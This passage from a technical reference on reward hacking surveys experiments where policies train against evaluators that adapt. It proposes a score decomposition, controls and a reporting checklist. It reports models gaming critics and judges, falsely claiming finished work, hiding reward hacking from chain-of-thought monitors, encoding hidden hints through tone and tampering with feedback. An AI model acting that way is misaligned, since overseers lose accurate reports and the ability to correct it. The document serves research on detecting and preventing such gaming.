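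FactScore supplied both the training reward and the final measure in this experiment, so no independent measure of truth could have exposed a policy that exploited FactScore itself. A policy might raise its score by restating a safe fact, since six of the seven claims that Wu and colleagues split from one sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok largely repeated one another.

The second experiment, on programming, measures success more independently, using separate benchmarks. The critic writes a test case, and the validator runs it on both the policy's program and a reference solution. The training problems came without reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had a language model write them and kept those that passed the dataset's imperfect tests. Training with the critic raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the dataset's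 tests raised it to 55.9. The policy's reward still depended on a fairly good check of correctness, so this too is mainly a study of a defence.

As the policy changed, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the policy exploiting patterns in the frozen critic's tests. They report that these tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and that the policy avoided detection by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs. The falling share alone doesn't establish this, because it would also fall if the policy made fewer mistakes. The difference in final results was small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the frozen critic raised the pass rate from 91.5% to 92.1% (one more problem solved), and the trained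 critic raised it to 93.3% (three more).

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to detect exploitation of a reward model during training and stop the policy from gaining by it. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the paper's method the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost the same as after ordinary training (78.6 against 79.2). GPT-4 classified 18.4% of programs as gaming their tests, instead of 56.9%. This defence also uses ground-truth measures, which help to select its training data.

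### An evaluator that looks for differences

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, rewards the evaluator for distinguishing between responses. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt. The evaluator reads them all and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights $w_m$. A separate, fixed model applies each criterion to each response, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The policy trains to raise this score.

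If $\bar v_m$ is the fraction of the eight responses that meet criterion $m$, the first part of the evaluator's reward is

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

A criterion that half the responses meet contributes 0.25 before weighting, one that a single response meets contributes about 0.11, and one that all or none meet contributes nothing. As the policy improves, every response passes broad criteria such as clarity, and the evaluator has to look for finer differences. But this part of the reward would be the same if every yes became a no, so it doesn't indicate which responses are better. The second part provides that information by applying the same criteria to seven older responses that already have a ranking and rewarding the evaluator for reproducing that ranking.

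This design could miss an exploit that has spread to every response. A criterion exposing the exploit would fail all eight responses, so it would earn nothing from the first part of the reward. The second part wouldn't help if the older responses didn't contain the exploit. The criterion wouldn't affect the policy either, because the policy's training compares scores within each set of eight. RLAC's critic, by contrast, earns its reward for finding a real fault, however common.

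The paper also compares evaluators trained on old and current policy responses. The evaluator $G_0$ and the policy $P_0$ both start as Qwen3-8B. Training the evaluator on responses from $P_0$ gives $G_1$, and training the policy with $G_1$ gives $P_1$. In the next round, one copy of $G_1$ trains on responses from $P_1$ and becomes $G_2$, while another continues training on responses from $P_0$. The copy trained on $P_1$'s responses improved more, and further training on $P_0$'s responses sometimes made the evaluator worse. Since both copies started from $G_1$, extra training alone can't explain the difference.

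The matching test of the policy is harder to interpret. Training $P_1$ with $G_2$ improved results on all four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, and training it with $G_1$ brought smaller gains. But $G_2$ had trained for longer than $G_1$ as well as on newer responses. Training $P_1$ with the copy that continued on outdated responses would have separated the two effects.

DynamicRubric uses no answer key in training. The researchers used questions with known answers in mathematics, science and coding only to test the finished policies, which did better than the starting model on all three. These tests are the closest DynamicRubric comes to a testbed with a known true reward. However, the policy trained on open-ended requests, where other language models judged its success. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 38.5% to 67.1%.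 The results on questions with known answers show that training didn't damage the policy's reasoning, but they don't show whether it exploited the evaluator on the requests it trained on. The paper warns that policies may learn to satisfy preferences peculiar to the model that applies the criteria.

An experimenter could close this gap by training on the mathematics problems with the same evaluator and using the answers only to score the policy. The proxy and the true reward would then apply to the same outputs.

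### A final test that nothing in training can change

When several parts of a system adapt at once, one of them may alter the measurement used to judge the result. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *CoHARL*, where they trained a policy to repair software while another model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept rewriting the harness. The harness is the program that gives the policy its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results.

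In their final evaluation, a repair counts only if every test that the bug had caused to fail now passes and every test that passed before still does, with no language model judging the result. The main comparison used 110 tasks dated after March 2026, later than any of the training tasks. The combined method resolved 27.6% of them, compared with 20.3% for training the policy alone and 21.2% for revising the harness alone. Each figure comes from a single training run.

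The training reward is more lenient. Before a small penalty for length, it is

$$1.5\,(0.9f + 0.1g) + b,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the originally failing tests that now pass, $g$ is the fraction of the others that still pass, and $b$ is a bonus of up to 0.175 for good working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it. Suppose an agent fixes nine of ten failing tests, breaks nothing and earns the full bonus. Its reward is 1.54, while a complete repair with no bonus earns 1.5. The strict test gives the first agent 0 and the second 1. Test results do enter training, so the policy isn't learning from a pure proxy, but the strict test can still show when partial success and tidy habits have taken the place of a working repair.

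Changes to the harness also altered what one score measured. The score, which was used to decide which groups of attempts to keep for training, originally included only test results, but some later versions of the harness added the bonuses. If the final evaluation had used this score, the definition of success would have changed during the experiment.

A harness could also have shown the policy the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues disabled this access in the original version and added a check that rejected attempts to restore it. In a separate search with a fixed policy, the check rejected all six proposed harnesses for this reason. Inspection found no access to the tests in the five new harnesses admitted in the main run, although Chen and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out other channels. In an earlier pilot, where the reward combined tests with a model's judgement, the rate at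 which the policy falsely reported finishing its work rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

Hiding the test code doesn't keep a test independent if the experimenter also uses the test to choose between versions. In an archived run, 32 of the 110 tasks in a larger monitored set had also been used to monitor development, so Chen and colleagues do not treat those scores as an independent test.

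### Fewer exploits or less visible ones

These systems suggest that training an evaluator alongside the policy reduces exploitation, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is more pessimistic. It argues that compressing many human aims into one score leaves blind spots, which often stabilise instead of disappearing when the policy and evaluator adapt to each other. It also argues that this mutual adaptation teaches the policy to treat the evaluator as something to game.

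The clearest evidence that training against an overseer can produce concealment comes from an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only their actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents learned to keep hacking without revealing it in their reasoning. But the monitor didn't learn from the concealed hacks, so the experiment can't show where mutual adaptation would settle.

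The survey's other evidence is less direct. It cites the repeated refitting by Wolf and colleagues, where each round brought a smaller gain. This shows that the repair was incomplete, but it is weak evidence about whether the remaining exploits were harder to see. The survey also cites tests in which models schemed after receiving a conflicting goal in their instructions, but no evaluator was learning in response. The survey describes such scenarios as stylised.

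The opposing evidence covers mutual adaptation, but only over short runs and for checkable faults. RLAC's reported runs lasted three to about sixteen rounds, and DynamicRubric's comparison of old and current evaluators covered two. RLAC used the validator's verdicts directly in the policy's reward, so an exploit that FactScore also failed to detect would have counted as an improvement.

The two positions are compatible, because as the policy and evaluator adapt to each other, the policy can lose the exploits that an outside check exposes and still rely on others. The source of the evaluator's corrections matters a great deal. Without a sound answer key, the policy can keep making an error that the evaluator accepts indefinitely. None of these experiments trained both sides for a long time while withholding the correct answers to the training tasks, which would test the survey's warning.

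### Resisting the policy and yielding to it

All these evaluators respond to the policy, but in the opposite direction from a rater who comes to enjoy flattery. When a policy uses a trick more often, an evaluator trained to resist it becomes less likely to reward the trick, while a rater who yields becomes more likely to. In the flattery example, past flattery $a'$ raised the score for present flattery $a$ by $1.5\,a'a$. Suppose a resisting evaluator subtracts that amount instead, which gives

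$$1 - a^2 + 0.2a - 1.5\,a'a.$$

| Reward source | Flattery without credit for influence | True quality | Flattery with full credit | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Yielding | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Resisting | 0.057 | 0.997 | 0.04 | 0.998 |

With the resisting evaluator, flattery swings from 0.1 to 0.025 to 0.081 under repeated retraining and settles at about 0.057. If the 1.5 were 2.4, flattery would alternate between 0.1 and 0 without settling. Crediting the policy for its influence on the evaluator now reduces flattery, because each use of flattery makes the evaluator stricter later. This helps only because the example contains a single trick. A policy with several tricks could use each one too rarely for the evaluator to learn it.

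Training against a resisting evaluator can therefore show whether a policy finds new deceptions faster than the evaluator learns to detect them. If the policy's score keeps rising while a withheld true reward falls, the policy is deceiving an evaluator that is being trained to catch it. That would be adversarial Goodhart in the sense of active manipulation. This setup can't easily show a policy learning to make its reward source more lenient, because using an exploit where the evaluator can detect it makes the evaluator stricter. That failure is possible with a yielding source but not with a fixed one.

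A critic is rewarded for finding faults, which doesn't quite match what the designer wants from the policy. When the critic and policy have opposed rewards, the policy can benefit from writing less because the critic then has less to criticize. The designer may lose useful content as a result, even if every fault the critic reports is real.

An experimenter can build a yielding evaluator on checkable tasks without making assumptions about human psychology. Zong and colleagues mention two systems that train a verifier together with a policy. RL Tango trains its verifier on whether the final answer is correct, while CoVerRL, designed for unlabelled problems, uses the policy's own majority answer as the label. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A verifier trained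 on the majority answer learns to accept the wrong one, and rewarding the policy for satisfying the verifier then makes that answer more common. The experimenter could run this loop twice on a mathematics dataset, rewarding the policy only through the verifier both times. The runs would differ only in whether the verifier's labels came from the answer key or the policy's majority answers, and the experimenter would score both policies against the answer key.

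## Telling manipulation of the source from ordinary over-optimisation

Suppose a run in the flattery example ends with a score of 1.16 and a true quality of 0.84. Training settles there when the rater responds to the policy and the policy gets no credit for influencing the rater. A rater who never changes and adds $0.8a$ for flattery from the start gives the score $1 - a^2 + 0.8a$. The best response to that rater is also $a = 0.4$, with the same score and quality. So we can't tell from the gap of 0.32 between score and quality whether the policy changed its rater or exploited a flaw the rater always had.

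Large gaps also appear with reward sources that never change. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. Both judges stayed fixed, so the policy can't have manipulated them in the sense of changing how they score. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as falling agreement between a frozen judge's verdicts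 and the correct answers.

### Splitting the score into three parts

The decomposition that follows is this reference's own construction. Let $R$ be the true reward and $r_T$ the reward source at the end of training. Let $r_0$ be an untouched copy of the source, meaning one that the policy's outputs have never reached. Averaged over the final policy's outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_T] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{true quality}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_0 - R]}_{\text{original error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_T - r_0]}_{\text{induced change}}.$$

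In the flattery example, the three parts are $1 - a^2$, $0.2a$ and $1.5a'a$.

| Run | Score | True quality | Original error | Induced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rater, $a = 0.1$ | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Responsive rater, no credit, $a = 0.4$ | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Responsive rater, full credit, $a = 1$ | 1.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Fixed rater who adds $0.8a$, $a = 0.4$ | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0 |

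Ordinary over-optimisation appears in the original error, while manipulation of the source appears in the induced change. The induced change can also be negative, for example when refitting with an incorruptible labeller lowers an exploit's score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) further divide the original error into mistakes in applying a rubric and flaws in the rubric itself. They identified mistakes in application by comparing their training judge with a panel of three stronger judges that used the same rubrics. They identified flaws in the rubrics by comparing judges that used them with judges that did not. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between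 15% and 21%. But judges without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, so using a better judge had not corrected for the flaws in the rubric.

A reward's original error does not always grow as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a test of a frozen reward calibrated on other models' answers. The test compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat as the policy changed.

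All three parts need a common scale. Wahi defines the gap as proxy reward minus true reward, and warns that it changes with the units and offset of either one. This matters especially for refitted reward models, because adding 3 to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged but make the induced change appear to be 3. An experimenter can prevent this by measuring each score relative to the same model's average score on a fixed set of reference answers to the same prompt.

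The decomposition also shows only how much each component contributes to the score, not how much of the lost quality it caused. For example, the original error contributes only 0.2 to the score at $a = 1$, but its share of the lost quality can't be inferred from that number. Finding out what caused the loss requires training other policies under different conditions.

### Five controls

The first two controls below need only extra scoring. The other three need extra training runs.

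| Control | What it isolates | Result in the flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the final outputs with a frozen copy of the source | How much of the score comes from a change in the source | At $a = 1$, the score falls from 1.70 to 0.20 |
| Score a fixed probe set before and after training | Whether the source changed, whatever the policy now writes | An answer with flattery 0.5 rises from 0.85 to 1.60 after full credit |
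| Train with the source's susceptibility set to zero | Ordinary over-optimisation | $a = 0.1$, quality 0.99 |
| Let the source respond, but remove credit for influence | Drift that training does not reward | $a = 0.4$, quality 0.84 |
| Train on a replay of another run's changing source | Exploitation of a shift that the policy did not cause | $a = 0.85$, quality 0.28 |

The closest published match to rescoring with a frozen copy of the reward source is the simulated recommender study by Carroll and colleagues, which scored the same recommended items by users' current and initial preferences. Subtracting the initial-preference score from the current-preference score gives an induced change of 7.57 for the long-term recommender and 3.72 for the myopic one. The myopic recommender optimised only for the next step, yet it benefited from a large change in its users' preferences. A large induced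 change therefore doesn't show that training rewarded the policy for causing it.

Rescoring outputs with a different judge tests whether an exploit works only on the original judge. *DRT* (2026) describes a model trained on a Qwen judge's scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash rescored its saved outputs from steps 0, 100 and 200, and their rewards correlated with the Qwen judge's at about 0.94 throughout. This is good evidence against an exploit specific to the Qwen judge. But a correlation would miss a uniform rise in scores, and judges could disagree because they use different criteria, even if neither has changed.

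A fixed probe set tests the source on the same outputs in every run, whereas rescoring the final policies' outputs tests it on different material each time. The set has to include behaviours that the policy might lead the source to score more highly, at several strengths. Plain answers alone would show no change even after the worst run, because the flattery rater gives them a score of 1 both before and after training. The set also has to include some behaviours that become apparent only during training, which the experimenter can add later if a frozen copy of the source can still supply the "before" score.

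In a simulation, the experimenter can sometimes inspect the reward source directly. Krueger and colleagues measured how far each user type's interests had moved from where they started and, separately, how much the mix of user types had changed. With both measurements, an experimenter can distinguish a policy that changes users' interests from one that drives some users away.

Rescoring gives an untouched source's score for the policy that training produced. Training with zero susceptibility shows what policy would have resulted if the source had been unable to respond. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes only the half of this comparison in which the source is fixed. It kept its judge frozen as a "strict control variable", so that no improvement could come from policy and judge adapting to each other, and left training with a changing judge to future work.

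*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* covers both the original error and the induced change. An agent collects apples in REALab, where movable blocks store its feedback. At each step, the researchers measured tampering, the induced change, as the difference between the feedback a function produced and the value the agent read from the blocks. For the standard agent, the function produced the true reward, so there was no original error and tampering accounted for the whole gap between the true reward and the value the agent read.

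| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, optimised one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent that learned directly from the true reward still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since moving them could not affect its training. An experimenter should therefore compare the other agents' tampering rates with 6%, not zero.

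The last two agents in the table learned from approval of single actions and ignored later feedback. The ordinary approval agent did not seek out blocks, but it used those it came across, because moving a block could raise the feedback on that same action. The decoupled agent received feedback on a separately drawn action, so the action that moved a block gained nothing from it. The two agents differ only in this respect, so comparing them isolates the effect of decoupling. Comparing them with standard reinforcement learning isolates the cause of a difference less well, because the approval came from a network trained on the true reward and already took long-term consequences into account.

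Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the supervision the same and changed only the horizon. In one task, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that those tests grade, so the same code can score differently depending on which tests the model wrote. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the code's later score, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. When training rewarded each step only for its own evaluation, the model's observed reward was lower, but its code did better on held-out tests. Both versions tried the exploit during training, so the difference came from what training reinforced, not from what the models found. In a gridworld from the same study, an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this task and reports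 hacking rates of 91.5% with standard training and 0.0% with the short horizon and ideal approval.

Blocking one route by which credit reaches a model can leave another open. In a loan task where nationality predicted the correct decision, Farquhar and colleagues had a model rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. When they instead rewarded the rewriting according to the decision a frozen model made from it, the rewriting model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It now gained by influencing the frozen model rather than by coordinating with its own later step. A run counts as free of credit only if no consequence of an output, including the choice between finished runs, feeds back into training.

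To replay a changing source, the experimenter records every state of the source during one run, then trains a new policy against that recorded sequence. The new policy's outputs are scored but can't alter the source. In the flattery example, a new policy that faces a rater already exposed to $a' = 1$ chooses $a = 0.85$, which lowers quality to 0.28. It scores 1.72, slightly above the 1.70 of the policy that changed the rater, because it exploits the shift without having to maintain it. A policy can therefore cause most of the loss in quality without manipulating the source. The new policy's score still includes an induced change of about 1.28, which another policy caused.

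The replay also separates the effect of the source responding to the policy from the effect of it changing at all. A changing source may be harder to exploit than a fixed one even if it changes at random, so comparing a frozen run with a responsive one mixes the two effects. In a replay, the source changes exactly as it did in the responsive run, but its changes do not depend on the new policy.

The precedent is a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built the equivalent for Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A passive agent learned from the same data as an active one, in the same order, but generally played much worse. Ostrovski and colleagues mainly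 attribute this to the passive agent's wrong estimates of the value of actions that the active agent had rarely taken. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses the same design.

That result is a reason to replay the source rather than the data. A new policy trained on another policy's outputs might fail for reasons unrelated to influence, so it should generate its own outputs for the recorded source to score. This is easy if the source is a refitted reward model and the experimenter saved its weights at each round. With people, the nearest equivalent is to have raters who have already spent weeks with one policy score a new one, although the raters will keep changing.

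The controls support a claim of manipulation if the policy's outputs changed the source in the policy's favour and the change was larger when training gave credit for it. If the source responds to the policy but training gives no credit for changing it, a run can meet only the first condition, and that result is better called "drift".

### How the judgement can go wrong

The gold judge may share the proxy's errors. Yang and colleagues treat their stronger judge as the best available estimate of quality but not as ground truth, so they draw no conclusions from the size of the gap between its scores and the proxy's. They rely instead on the divergence between the two curves, because a constant bias would shift the judge's whole curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy's rose. They concede that the judge's errors might change as the policy changes, which this argument can't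 rule out. They therefore also looked at the answers and found that, late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Looking for divergence between judges fails if the policy deceives both, as happened to Liu and colleagues. Using a stronger judge doesn't reliably prevent this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but that both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They also used a measure that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did in all four main runs.

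Errors shared by the source and the gold judge affect claims about the source less than claims about quality. Suppose the gold judge also adds $0.2a$ for flattery. At $a = 1$, the measured quality is then 0.2 instead of 0, and the original error appears to be 0. The induced change is still 1.5, because it is measured by comparing the source only with its own earlier copy. An experimenter without a trustworthy measure of quality can therefore still show that a policy changed its rater, but not that the change did harm.

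**The truth may change during training.** For example, a frozen judge may keep accepting an answer that names a country's president after an election has made it wrong. The gap between the judge's reward and the true reward then widens, although neither the policy nor the judge has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts such changes by cause, and shows that a change in the target can make a predictor less accurate while its inputs look the same. The experimenter can check for this by saving some outputs from the start of training and computing their true reward again at the end. If the same outputs now receive a different true reward, the truth has changed.

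**The source may change for reasons unrelated to the policy.** *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes shifts caused by a deployed model from external ones, such as an ageing population. Raters get tired, follow the news and use other chatbots. If these influences alone would have brought the flattery rater's expectation to 0.2, only half of the 0.24 at $a = 0.4$ is due to the policy. The untouched copy should therefore be a panel recruited at the end that has not been exposed to the policy, rather than a copy from the first day.

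*Rubric Dropout* deliberately changes the reward source in a way that is unrelated to the policy. At each training step, its method ignores a random subset of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one of them no longer earns reward every time. The same answer can score differently at two steps, but the source isn't policy-responsive, because the choice of criteria depends only on the prompt and the step number. Comparing a probe set's scores at those two steps would wrongly suggest that the source had changed in response to training. Scoring the probe set with the full rubric would avoid this error. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science.

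*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests for influence by replacing a model's predictions with a fixed pattern that reverses at regular intervals, then checking whether the incoming data follow the reversals. Unrelated drift is unlikely to follow that schedule. An experimenter could test raters the same way, by alternating weeks of flattering and plain answers and checking whether the probe scores alternate too. In the paper's experiments, longer intervals made influence easier to detect because it had more time to build up. The test also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no influence, despite a nominal significance level of 1%, so an experimenter should first try it on a source that can't respond to the policy.

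**The policy may be able to influence the reward source only through a weakness that the designer planted.** *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that adds known biases to a judge so that researchers can locate the step at which exploitation begins. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six injected biases and never exploited two others. Some of the six would have looked harmless in a shorter run, so a policy's failure to exploit a planted weakness is only limited evidence that the weakness is harmless.

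Influence that the designer plants is more useful for checking the controls. If the designer sets the flattery rater's susceptibility to 1.5, the estimate from the probe set should be 1.5, and the run with zero susceptibility should show no induced change. Comparisons between runs are also more reliable than absolute amounts, since some of the change may be built into the simulation, as it is in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service.

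### A reporting checklist

This checklist is also this reference's own construction. A report on a responsive testbed should state:

- what the true reward measures, when the experimenter fixed its definition, and whether anything in training or model selection used it;
- the proxy reward, the true reward and the frozen copy's score at regular checkpoints, as three separate curves on a stated scale;
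- the probe set's scores before and after training, alongside those from a source that the policy never reached;
- the results with zero susceptibility, without credit, with full credit and with a replayed source, including the number of random seeds for each;
- every route by which later scores can affect training, such as the horizon, the discount factor and the choice between runs;
- how strongly and how quickly the source responds, whether the designer measured or chose those values, and what happens at other values;
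- whether the result is over-optimisation of a fixed flaw, drift or manipulation, and which control rules out the other two.
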